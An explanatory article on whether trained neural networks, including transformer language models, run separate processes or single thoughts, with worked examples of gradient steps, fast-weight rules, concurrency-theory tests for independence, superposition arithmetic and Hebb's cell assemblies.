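# Separate processes and single thoughts in trained neural networks

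## Training a network and running it

An artificial neural network is a computation made of many simple parts, called units, with connections of different strengths between them. Many of the units can compute at the same time, which raises the question of whether a trained network contains separate processes running side by side or performs only one large parallel computation. A language model is a network that continues text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If such a model has anything worth calling thoughts, it is unclear what "a single thought" could refer to when every unit takes part in many things at once.

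A network's weights are stored numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and they change while engineers train the network. When people use the network afterwards, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers that the units take on for a particular input, change from moment to moment. Any search for separate processes in a running model therefore has to focus, with some exceptions, on the activations. People sometimes picture the network making many weight updates at once, each belonging to one of several parallel trains of thought, but this confuses training a network with running it.

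The distinction is older than language models. In *The Architecture of Mind*, an early statement of the approach that models cognition with networks of simple units, Rumelhart used one rule for computing new activations and another for modifying connections. He assumed that the states of units hold only very short-term storage, while the connections hold long-term storage. He also insisted that there is "no executive or other overseer", only units that each do a small job on the signals from their neighbours. If such a network contains separate processes, they have to come from the pattern of connections, because no supervising component sets them up.

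A network can store many things without doing many things at the same time. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) illustrates this with a toy network. Four units stand for the look of an object and four for its smell, with sixteen connections between them. One set of sixteen weights makes the look of a rose produce the smell of a rose, and another set does the same for a grilled steak. Adding the two sets together, number by number, gives weights that do both jobs, provided that the two visual patterns are uncorrelated. The same sixteen numbers then hold both associations all the time, but when the network receives the look of a rose, only the rose's smell appears in the activations.

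### One gradient step by hand

A slightly different toy network illustrates a weight update. It has two input numbers, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit, connected by six weights. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. A unit that follows this rule is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The output unit just adds up its weighted inputs. Units at the same depth form a layer, and one run of the computation through all the layers, from input to output, is a forward pass.

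Suppose the inputs are (1, 2). The first hidden unit has weights (0.5, 0.25), so its activation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0. The second has weights (−0.5, 0.5), so its activation is −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The output weights are (1, 2), so the output is 1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0.

Running the network again on the same inputs always gives 2.0. With the inputs (2, 1), the hidden activations become 1.25 and 0 (the second unit's sum is −0.5, which the ReLU rule turns into zero), and the output is 1.25. The activations change but all six weights stay the same, as is normal when using a trained network.

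Training adds a target and a correction. Suppose the right output for (1, 2) is 1.0. The loss is a number for how wrong the network is, here half the squared error: half of (2.0 − 1.0)², or 0.5. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. A gradient step then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

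The learning rate, here 0.01, controls the size of the step. The gradient for an output weight is the error times the activation of its hidden unit. The gradient for a hidden weight is the error times that unit's output weight times the input, or zero if the unit's ReLU is off. The error is 1.0, so the six weights change as follows.

| Connection | Old weight | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
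| First input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Second input to first hidden unit | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| First input to second hidden unit | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.52 |
| Second input to second hidden unit | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| First hidden unit to output | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Second hidden unit to output | 2 | 0.5 | 1.995 |

A new forward pass on (1, 2) gives hidden activations of 0.95 and 0.40 and an output of about 1.74. The loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27. The step has also changed the output for (2, 1), an input it did not use, from 1.25 to about 1.20.

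The weight updates are parallel in that all six happen at once, but they come from the same error and only make sense together, as components of one correction. Training a language model repeats such steps a great many times, with billions of weights and with gradients averaged over many pieces of text. That does not make the updates separate trains of thought, even during training.

Recurrent networks carry information over from one run to the next, because their activations at one step are part of their input at the following step. Their ordinary weights are still frozen once training ends, and only the vector of activations changes over time, as Irie and Gershman explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025).

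### A transformer's forward pass

The transformer is the standard design for current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, the model maintains a vector, a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token is likely to come next.

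Positions exchange information through attention. From the vector at each position, three weight matrices produce three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. As Irie and Gershman set out, the model then

- compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, which gives one score for each position;
- converts the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, with a function called softmax, which exaggerates differences (scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12);
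- adds up the values from those positions, each multiplied by its fraction.

In symbols, the output at position t is α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ, where the v's are the values and the α's the fractions. The α's are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every input, although engineers often call them "attention weights". The actual weights are the entries of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. A layer normally contains several attention heads. Each head carries out these steps with its own queries, keys and values, and the layer then combines their results. Feedforward blocks sit between the attention steps. They process each position separately and have much the same form as the toy network above.

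Some networks use only a fraction of their weights in each pass. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, a large open model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (mostly weights) but activates only 104 billion, about 4 per cent of them, for each token. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which contains many alternative feedforward blocks and uses a small routing computation to select a few of them for each token.

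The units and attention heads within a layer run in parallel. So do the positions in a prompt, because the whole prompt is available from the start and a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. The layers run one after another because each needs the output of the previous ones. Tokens are also generated one after another. In the standard arrangement, a forward pass yields one new token, the software adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text, with the keys and values of earlier positions cached to save work. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so a 500-token answer takes about 46,500 layer computations in sequence, each made up of a very large number of parallel operations.

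McClelland and his co-authors proposed a similar combination of sequential and parallel processing in people. They wrote that human thinking is plainly sequential on a scale of seconds, with perhaps two or three changes of state a second, and their models were meant to describe the parallel activity inside each state. The comparison with language models is loose, but it shows why calling a computation "parallel" settles so little. A chip that multiplies a thousand numbers by a thousand weights simultaneously gets the same answer, apart from rounding, as a person who does the sums one at a time on paper. Simultaneity is a matter of how the computation is executed, so finding out whether some of the sums form a group that runs independently of the others requires examining which sums depend on which.

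### Processes on the server

In an operating system, a "process" is a running program with its own region of memory, which the system schedules alongside other programs. Companies that offer language models run processes in this sense, and an engineer could list them, but this is not the sense meant here.

A list of the operating-system processes running a model would not show how the model's computation is structured. A large model may not fit on one chip, so engineers split its matrices over several for reasons of memory and speed, perhaps with one process in charge of each chip. Together, these processes carry out a single forward pass. A bigger chip would make the split unnecessary.

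The opposite arrangement, in which one copy of the weights serves many conversations at once, is just as common. To use the hardware efficiently, a server collects, say, 32 conversations into a batch, stacks their activations, and multiplies the whole stack by each weight matrix in turn. The activations of one conversation do not normally enter the sums of another, so the 32 computations are separate in about as strong a sense as one could want. Within each conversation, the model performs the same computation it would have performed alone, and that computation may or may not have separable parts.

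### Weights that change during use

The rule that weights stay fixed in use does have exceptions, and in 2026 they are no longer exotic.

Irie and Gershman trace the idea to the 1980s, when several researchers criticised fixed weights as a limitation. Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987, proposed networks in which the effective strength of a connection combines a slowly changing part with a rapidly changing one. Neither proposal included a way to learn how the rapid part should change. Jürgen Schmidhuber supplied one in the early 1990s. In his design, a slow network, whose weights are fixed after ordinary training, changes the weights of a second network as each input arrives. The second network's weights, called fast weights, act as a short-term memory.

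The update can be very simple. For each token the slow network produces a key k and a value v, and the memory is a matrix W that should return v when it meets k. One widely used rule, the delta rule, is

W′ = W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

Here Wk is what the memory currently returns for the key, v − Wk is how far that falls short of the desired value, and η sets how strongly to correct it. Multiplying by kᵀ (the key written as a row) confines the correction to the part of the memory that the key addresses. Take a memory of two numbers, (0, 0), with η = 1. A token with key (1, 0) and value 3 changes it to (3, 0). If a later token has the same key and the value 5, the shortfall is 2, so the memory becomes (5, 0) and the new value replaces the old. Schmidhuber's original rule added v times kᵀ for each token, and would have given (8, 0), which adds the two values together. The delta rule is a training rule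 from 1960. Rumelhart listed it among the ways a network's connections may change with experience, and it now runs inside the forward pass, token by token, during use.

A derivation by Irie and Gershman suggests that whether these numbers are weights or activations is partly a question of wording. Without the softmax, attention outputs the matrix of values times the product of the keys with the query, V(Kᵀq), which equals (VKᵀ)q. In the first form, the model holds a growing list of keys and values, which anyone would call activations. In the second, it holds one matrix of fixed size and adds to it at each token, which is Schmidhuber's additive rule.

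Large released models now work partly this way. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent models from Qwen, Kimi, Z.ai and others whose layers combine the delta rule with a gate, a factor that makes old contents fade. In Kimi's version, Kimi Delta Attention, each channel of the memory fades at its own rate. Kimi K3 uses this version in 69 of its 93 layers. Something weight-like therefore changes while such a model is in use, although the trained matrices that produce the keys, values and gates stay fixed.

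Test-time training applies gradient steps like the one worked out above while the model is in use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) have the model predict each token of the text it is given and adjust its weights to reduce the loss, so that information about the text ends up in the weights. They start with a transformer without any attention, which has no memory of earlier tokens and can only guess the next token from the current one. When it takes a gradient step after each token, and training has prepared its starting weights for this, it predicts almost as well as a model with full attention, at least over the 128 tokens of that test.

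Their full method is more cautious. It keeps attention but limits it to the last 8,000 tokens. It updates only the feedforward blocks in the last quarter of the network, and pairs each with an unchanging block to protect what the model learned before. The updates come once per thousand tokens, so even this model computes with fixed weights most of the time. Versions with 3 billion parameters matched full attention in predicting texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. They were much worse at exact recall, because the changing weights hold a compressed impression of the text rather than a copy. When asked to retrieve a pass-key from a text of 128,000 tokens, the test-time-trained model succeeded 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the model with full attention.

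Later work applies the same idea to existing models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) builds on a method that changes some of a model's feedforward weights as the model processes text. *Select-TTT* (2026) tests a selective variant on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. Most such designs make only temporary changes. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, resets the fast weights to their learned starting values between sequences, so changes made during one text don't carry over to the next.

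Test-time training with key-value binding, one family of these methods, comes closer than anything else to the picture of parallel weight updates in a working network. Each of the layers concerned contains a small network with its own loss, which takes gradient steps to associate keys with values as the tokens come in. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to doubt that these small networks are separate learners, each memorising its own material. They retrained such models with the sign of the inner update reversed, so that every step made the small networks worse at their supposed task. Performance hardly changed. On a language model, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) went from 16.43 to 16.19. When they instead gave an ordinary trained model extra inner steps,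 the inner loss improved but the model's performance declined.

Liu and colleagues also proved that if the last layer of the small network is linear, its output is a form of attention without softmax, in which a running sum of key-value products is applied to a query. The proof covers key-value binding but not the method of Tandon and colleagues, which has a single loss at the end of the whole network. Even in this form, a small network with several layers still has changing weights, in the functions that transform the keys and queries. But the proof means that a literal gradient step taken during use may only be a way of mixing earlier tokens into the current one.

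A layer with a private memory still depends on earlier layers. In the design that *Universal Test-Time Training* starts from, each layer has its own fast weights, but the keys and values it writes into those weights come from the residual stream, which all the earlier layers have already added to.

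## What would count as a separate process

Whether a layer with its own fast weights counts as a separate process depends on how independent a process must be. Computer scientists who study concurrency, in which several things happen at once, have a fairly exact answer for software, and much of it applies to networks.

### Processes in concurrency theory

*Cognition, Concurrency Theory and Reverberations in the Brain* (Bowman and Su, 2011) traces the notion of a process to a complaint about Petri nets, an early notation for concurrent systems. A Petri net is one flat diagram, so engineers cannot examine a part of it in isolation, and they have to redesign the whole when they add a part. The computer scientist Robin Milner was among the critics, and he and others developed process calculi, notations with an operator for running components in parallel. Each component has its own thread of control,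 meaning its own sequence of steps. It communicates with other components only through a stated list of channels, called its interface, and they cannot access its inner workings.

Bowman and Su use the term "encapsulation" to mean that a component keeps its behaviour when someone connects it to others. One of their examples is a stop-and-wait protocol. A sender transmits a message and waits for the receiver's acknowledgement before it transmits the next, while a third component carries messages and acknowledgements between them. The protocol follows these rules whatever an engineer connects it to, although a badly designed partner can leave each side waiting for the other.

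The sender still counts as a separate process even though it waits for acknowledgements from the receiver, because nothing else about the receiver affects it. Processes can also contain other processes. The component that carries the traffic has one part for messages and another for acknowledgements, so the whole arrangement can be counted as one process, three or four. The number of processes in a system depends on the level of detail used to describe it.

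### Four tests for a network

Nobody writes a list of channels for a trained network, so any internal boundaries have to show up in how its activations behave, and they will be matters of degree. The requirements of concurrency theory then become four tests.

- Separable state: some quantity in the network can take different values while everything else stays the same. It may be the activation of a group of units, or a combination of many activations, such as a weighted sum.
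- Nearly independent dynamics: the quantity's next value depends mainly on its own current value and on the network's input, and only slightly on the rest of the state.
- Persistence: the quantity keeps evolving in this way for many steps, so that it has a history.
- Specific effect: a change to the quantity alters some part of what the network goes on to do and leaves the other parts largely as they were.

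The test of independence is the most demanding one. Divide the state of a network into two parts, a and b. The next value of a is then some function of both parts and the input:

a′ = f(a, b, input)

The test is to change b while holding a and the input fixed, and measure how much a′ changes. If a′ does not change, a runs independently of b. If a′ changes as much as it would after a similar change to a, the division into a and b is arbitrary. Changing b is necessary because two quantities that respond to the same input can rise and fall together without affecting each other. The dependence may also run in only one direction, as it does between the layers of a transformer in a single forward pass.

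The 32 conversations that share a batch on a server pass all four tests. The six weight updates in the worked example of training fail the independence test, because each depends on an error that all six weights contributed to. The tests also assume that the quantities are reasonably simple functions of the activations, because someone free to define them in any way could find almost any process in almost any system.

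### Two connected units

It is tempting to think that a network in which every unit affects every other must be a single process. A network of two units is enough to show that this does not follow. Call their activations x and y, and suppose that in each cycle

x′ = 0.7x + 0.2y

y′ = 0.2x + 0.7y

Each unit affects the other in every cycle. Adding the two equations gives x′ + y′ = 0.9(x + y), and subtracting them gives x′ − y′ = 0.5(x − y). The sum of the activations shrinks to nine tenths of its value per cycle and the difference to half of its value, and neither has any influence on the other. Starting from (1, 0), the network goes through these states:

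| Cycle | x | y | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.302 | 0.729 | 0.125 |

The sum and the difference of x and y each follow their own rule, although the columns for x and y look entangled. Adding 0.1 to both units raises the sum by 0.2 and does not change the difference. Adding 0.1 to only one unit changes both, so a researcher who altered one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that everything in this network interacts with everything else. The sum also decays more slowly, with 35 per cent of its original value left after ten cycles, compared with 0.1 per cent for the difference.

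However, any network that follows a linear rule like this one, with connections equally strong in both directions, has this kind of independence. If it has a thousand units, it has a thousand independent combinations of activations (called eigenvectors), and every cycle multiplies each of them by a fixed number. Few people would say that the network is running a thousand processes, because each of these quantities can only fade, grow or keep its size. Useful computation needs nonlinear steps, which can destroy the independence.

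Suppose the two units pass their results through a ReLU and someone sets the starting state to (1, −1). The sum is 0 and the difference is 2. The linear rule would give (0.5, −0.5), whose sum is still 0, but the ReLU turns this into (0.5, 0), whose sum is 0.5. Starting from (0, 0), where the sum is also 0, the next sum would be 0. So with the ReLU, the next sum depends on the difference as well as the current sum.

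In the next cycle the state becomes (0.35, 0.1). The sum has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45 and the difference from 0.5 to 0.25, which match the earlier factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The weights are all non-negative, and now both activations are too, so the ReLU no longer changes any values. The sum and difference are independent again and will stay so unless a new input pushes an activation below zero. Whether this network has two independent parts therefore depends on its state. The same may hold for a trained network, where two quantities could be independent on one input and dependent on another.

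### A component that loses its behaviour

Bowman and Su wanted to know whether researchers could build large models of the mind from neural components, the way engineers build software from processes. Psychologists often describe the mind as a set of components. For instance, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's theory of working memory has one store for speech sounds and another for visual material, which operate independently and at the same time. Bowman and Su doubted that neural networks could provide such components, and built a small example to show why.

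It begins with two units, Z and X, that inhibit each other with a weight of −1. Each unit also receives a constant excitatory input and a constant inhibitory one, and the inhibitory input is stronger for X (0.2 compared with 0.1, both with a weight of −3). In every cycle, a unit's new activation is a mixture of its old activation and an S-shaped function of its total input. Soon after the inputs come on, Z settles at a high activation and X at a low one. This winner-take-all component might model a choice between pressing a left and a right button, with X standing for the less expected response.

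Next they added a component A with two units, one excited by Z and the other by X. As long as signals only run forward from Z and X to A, the winner-take-all component behaves exactly as before, because A cannot affect it.

Bowman and Su then removed the constant inhibitory inputs to Z and X and let the units of A supply the inhibition, with the same weight of −3. Z and X now each excite a unit that inhibits them. When either becomes active, it causes its own suppression, which then removes the cause of the suppression. Both activations oscillate, and neither unit clearly wins. Finally, they changed the biases of the units in A (constants that make a unit harder or easier to activate) from −1 and −2 to −10. This restored the winner-take-all behaviour without any change to Z, X or the connections.

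They concluded that neural networks, especially those with feedback, are as flat as Petri nets, in that their behaviour has to be considered all at once because changes in one place can upset a component elsewhere. This did not surprise them, since people use neural networks partly because each unit can take account of many influences at the same time.

The example is not enough to support this conclusion, because it is a hand-built network of four units that its designers call "loaded". It shows that drawing a box around some units does not make them a process. It also shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to tell whether they are one, since the same diagram gave oscillation with one set of biases and stable behaviour with another. It cannot show that training never produces encapsulated components. The recovery at the end is also weaker evidence for encapsulation than it may seem. Biases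 of −10 nearly silence the units of A, so the winner-take-all component recovers its behaviour mainly because A has stopped interfering. Two components that both stayed active and kept their behaviour would have been better evidence.

The component may not even have lost anything. Z and X follow the same equations throughout, with the same mutual inhibition. "Winner-take-all" described their behaviour under steady inputs, and the feedback replaced a steady input with a varying one. Bowman and Su excuse a protocol that stalls because of a bad partner, since its rules have not changed, and the same reasoning seems to apply to Z and X. The test of independence avoids this dispute about the component's "real" behaviour because it measures only how much the next state of Z and X depends on the state of A. With the weak biases this dependence is heavy, so the two components do not count as separate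 processes, but with the strong biases there is hardly any.

### Three readings of "a single thought"

A separate process and a single thought need not be the same thing. Asking whether a network has one thought at a time or many could mean at least three things, and the two-unit network contains an example of each.

On the pattern reading, a thought is the network's whole activation pattern at one instant, such as (0.7, 0.2), so a network has exactly one thought at any time by definition. On the episode reading, a thought is a stretch of activity lasting many cycles, such as the decline of the sum from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. Several episodes can overlap, as the declines of the sum and the difference do. On the content reading, a thought is one content within the pattern that a researcher could change on its own, such as the current value of the sum. A pattern may hold many contents at once, and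 none of them has to last beyond that instant.

The readings require different evidence. Showing that two episodes are separate takes all four tests, while contents need only a separable state and a specific effect. A network can therefore have one thought on the pattern reading, two on the episode reading and several hundred on the content reading at the same moment.

Applying the pattern reading to a language model also requires choosing what counts as "one instant." It could be the residual stream at one position after one layer, the residual streams at all positions after that layer, or everything the model computes in the forward pass that produces one token.

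### The argument that networks do one thing at a time

Early researchers on neural networks had a reason to think that a network could hold only one item at a time. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items. Different items, such as the smell of a rose and the smell of a steak, are alternative patterns over the same units, and only one of them is active at a time.

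This makes it hard to represent two items together. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, a network cannot represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, because it would need both patterns at once. Hinton and colleagues solved the problem with separate groups of units, or modules, one for whoever does the liking and another for what they like. Each module can hold any item, but only one at a time. They expected a similar division on a larger scale, with different modules for mental images and sentence structures, while two mental images would compete for the same module.

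A network that can hold several items may still not represent which properties belong to which item. Suppose that ten units stand for the columns of a grid and ten for its rows. A dot in column 2 and row 7 activates the units for that column and that row. Adding a second dot in column 5 and row 3 activates two more, but dots at (2, 3) and (5, 7) would activate the same four units. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Having a unit for every combination of column and row solves it, but takes 100 units instead of 20. If two processes shared a code like the 20-unit one, their contents could get mixed up even though all of them were present.

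For these reasons they thought a network would handle one complex structure at a time, unless it had several copies of the whole apparatus. They didn't regard this as a defect, since people are also severely limited in how many structures of the same kind they can process at once. They suggested that the symbols in a person's thinking may correspond to successive states of one large interactive network, which is the pattern reading of a thought.

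Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, did regard doing one thing at a time as a defect in neural networks. He found it amusing that connectionists, who favoured these networks, boasted about parallelism. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argued that the networks' uniformity and interconnectedness made them "virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time". He made an exception for basic association, the retrieval of one pattern from another. He thought that networks failed at activities such as parsing a sentence or searching through a tree of possibilities essentially because they lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory.

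In terms of the three readings, Minsky was denying that networks could sustain several episodes. The two-unit example answers, at least in principle, the part of his argument that rests on interconnectedness, because two fully connected units can carry two independent quantities. Minsky proposed that the brain keeps different kinds of thinking in different "agencies", which need not be entirely separate in space. On his account, hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" sets off a visual image, a sense of the movements involved and assumptions about the people, all at once.

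His point about memory was reasonable for many networks of the time. It is a weaker objection for a transformer, which keeps the keys and values of every earlier position in its context. But a large memory is not enough for separate processes, which would also have to use different parts of that memory, or at least different contents in it, without disturbing one another.

### Shared units and specific contents

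If every unit takes part in many things, it may seem that no content could be specific. Hinton and colleagues worked out a case where it can. In their network, the spelling of a word activates some intermediate units, each of which also responds to many other words. An intermediate unit supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any of its words, and a feature becomes active only if all the active intermediate units support it. Features of the right word always pass this test. A wrong feature passes only if each of the active units happens to have some other word with that feature, and the probability of this is

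(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

Here p is the proportion of words that have the feature, w is the number of words that share an intermediate unit, and u is the number of intermediate units that a word activates. If 1 per cent of words have the feature, 40 words share each unit and each word activates 10 units, the probability is about 0.000013. A single unit gives very little information about which word is present, but the ten together determine it almost completely.

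They also trained a small network of this general kind, with 20 intermediate units, to connect 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. It gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. When they removed one intermediate unit, the network usually made slightly more errors on several words rather than losing any single word completely. Damaged networks made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of those errors they produced the exact meaning of another word.

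Given these results, a researcher applying the test of a specific effect to a distributed network should change a whole pattern across many units, like the sum or the difference in the two-unit network. Removing a single unit does a little damage to many contents, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network has no separate contents.

### Many contents in one vector

In this word network the units represent one word at a time. The chapter by Hinton and colleagues also describes a way to represent several items together. The network combines each item with its role, which gives one pattern for "chimpanzee as the one who likes" and another for "onion as the thing liked". It then adds the patterns together. Researchers now use the term "superposition" for adding several contents together in one activation vector. It works if each content has its own direction in the space of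 possible activations.

We can read a content out of the sum by multiplying the vector entry by entry with the content's direction and adding up the products. If all directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the result is 1 for a content that is present and 0 for one that is absent. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so a network that stores more than d contents has to use directions that overlap a little.

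Randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space usually overlap very little. If each of a direction's d entries is either 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin toss, then the overlap between two such directions is a sum of d terms, each 1/d or −1/d. The terms mostly cancel, so the size of the overlap is typically about √d × 1/d = 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

When k contents are present, each of them adds a small random overlap to any reading. These overlaps partly cancel, so the total noise is about √k times a single overlap, or √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude for this interference. With 25 active contents in 10,000 dimensions the noise is about 0.05, and with 2,500 it is about 0.5. The table assumes that the noise is bell-shaped, that the network stores 100,000 contents in all, and that a content counts as present when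 its reading is above 0.5.

| Active contents | Typical noise | Chance that an absent content seems present | Contents wrongly read as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | practically zero | none |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.6 per cent | about 620 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 16 per cent | about 15,500 |

With 25 active contents the readings are almost perfect, but with 400 the false contents outnumber the true ones. A network can store far more contents than it has dimensions, but the number active together must be far smaller than the number of dimensions. On the content reading, then, a set of units can hold more than one item at a time, contrary to the old conclusion, though the early researchers were right that sharing units has a drawback.

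This scheme spreads each content over the whole vector, so no content has a particular place in it. *Hyperdimensional computing*, a style of computing with long random vectors, depends on this property. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes such codes as holographic, because any part of the vector represents the same thing as the whole, only less precisely. Reading 25 active contents from a quarter of 10,000 components raises the noise from 0.05 to 0.1, but all 25 can still be read.

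Trained networks learn their directions rather than drawing them at random. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that using similar patterns for similar things helps a network generalise, so what it learns about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas. Similar patterns also overlap more, so similar contents should interfere with each other more than the figures for random directions suggest.

### Computing with superposed contents

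A network has to do something with the contents of a vector before they count as computations, let alone processes. Several recent theoretical papers study how much a network can do at once. They usually call the contents features, and treat each feature as either present or absent. The standard task is to compute many ANDs, where the AND of two features is present exactly when both of them are. One ReLU unit can compute the AND of a single pair by adding the two features and subtracting 1, since 1 + 1 − 1 is 1 and every other combination gives zero or less.

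*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on how many such results a network can compute. The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 features and has to compute 10,000 particular ANDs. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and choosing one for each of the 10,000 outputs takes about 189,000 bits of information. The network can store that information only in its weights. If the layer has n × n weights of 8 bits each, 8n² has to be at least 189,000, so the layer needs at least 154 units.

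In general, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) units, so a network with n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 units, this is several million features, ignoring constant factors. The limit is well above the number of units because it depends on the number of weights. The proof also covers networks that give wrong outputs for some inputs. Representing features without computing them takes far fewer units, since the number of units only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of features.

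Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. When each feature contributes to only a few results, they assign each result a random set of units, which they call an output channel. The two features that the result depends on both send their signals to every unit in the channel. Each unit subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so these features turn it on only when both are present. Each channel is dedicated to one result, but channels share units, so a unit may also come on because of another result's features. The next step averages over the whole channel, and a final threshold removes the weak false signals. They report that later work with Dan Alistarh found the same mechanism in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

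*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a different construction, which makes the ANDs of all pairs of features available at once. Each unit takes input from a random selection of features and turns on if at least two of them are present. Averaging over the units that take input from both features in a pair shows whether both are present. Noise from other features mostly averages out. The remaining noise would grow from layer to layer, perhaps exponentially, so the construction includes extra layers that push every value back towards 0 or 1.

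In the two-unit network, a ReLU made two independent quantities interfere, but in these constructions nonlinear steps keep contents apart. They greatly shrink or remove small errors, such as a reading of 0.05 that should be 0, before the next layer can respond to them. Hänni and colleagues mention weak evidence for error correction in a real language model, GPT-2 small, from 2019. In follow-up experiments, small changes to its activations hardly affected its output.

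They also proved that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights contains the ANDs of its input features in a form that a weighted sum can read out. A researcher could therefore find a content in the activations that the network doesn't use. Reading a content out is not enough to pass the test of a specific effect, which requires changing the content and observing what happens.

How far these theorems apply to networks of realistic size is unclear. Hänni and colleagues bound the error of their simplest construction by a constant times (log m)⁴/√d, for m features and d units. If that constant is 1, the bound for 1,000 features drops below 1 only when there are about 5 million units, ten times as many as needed to give each pair of features its own unit. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound alone tells us little about networks with a few thousand units per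 layer.

Li and colleagues obtained much sharper figures for a simpler arrangement, in which every AND has its own output unit and all the output units read from one shared vector. Their formulas are exact only in the limit of very large networks. For 25 active features out of 100,000, they give between about 3,900 and 5,900 dimensions, depending on how strictly one counts errors and sets the thresholds. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where 10,000 dimensions were more than enough. For 2,500 active features, even the most favourable formula gives nearly 700,000 dimensions.

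The analysis also found that some dependence between the results remains. All the output units read from the same vector, so noise that distorts the reading of one feature can spoil every AND that involves that feature. Errors therefore tend to cluster, and computations that share a vector may fail together even when they are logically unrelated.

An AND that a layer computes in a single step has no history, so it fails the test of persistence. But the theorem of Hänni and colleagues about deep networks covers any arrangement of such logical operations over many layers, as long as few features are active at a time. Two circuits with no wires between them can be treated as one large circuit. If the combined circuit is large enough, the theorem implies that some network narrower than it can carry out both, with units that respond to features from both. Neither circuit affects the other, except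 through noise that the correcting layers keep small. Two separate processes can thus run for many steps on the same units.

The two halves still share a limit. If one suddenly activates many features, the noise rises for both, and past a certain point the correcting layers can no longer remove it. Adler and Shavit's construction has a similar weakness, since the number of units it needs grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. All this theory assumes that only a small fraction of features is active at any time, and Hänni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks behave this way.

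## Feedback networks and patterns that last many cycles

The theorems about superposition concern networks in which activity passes through a series of layers. In a network with feedback (a recurrent network), activity can continue after the input that started it stops. By the 1940s, psychologists were using this possibility to explain thought.

### Hebb's cell assemblies

In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) wanted to explain why behaviour depends on more than the latest stimulus. Attention and expectation, for example, change how an animal responds to the same sight. He proposed that frequent repetition of a stimulus slowly strengthens the connections among a scattered group of brain cells, until the group, which he called a cell assembly, can act briefly as a closed system. One active assembly can help set off another, and Hebb identified thinking with a series of these activations,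 which he called a phase sequence.

The physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó had stressed that activity in a short loop of cells, each exciting the next, would die out within about a hundredth of a second. Cells need time to recover after firing, and the activity may return too soon. To explain how activity could last longer, Hebb proposed a network with many alternative routes. In his diagram, one pathway fires at steps 1 and 4, and the next pathway in the loop fires at step 2. When the activity returns to this second pathway at step 5, it may not have recovered, but the activity can continue along another route that is ready. The second pathway doesn't fire again until step 14.

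Hebb thought that such "alternating" activity might often last for half a second or a second. He based this figure on psychologists' estimates of how long a single conscious content lasts, not on recordings of cells.

An assembly's pattern of activity changes as different cells fire at different moments. If five routes lead to a certain point, any three of them may be enough to keep the activity going. The event that lasts for half a second is a series of many patterns.

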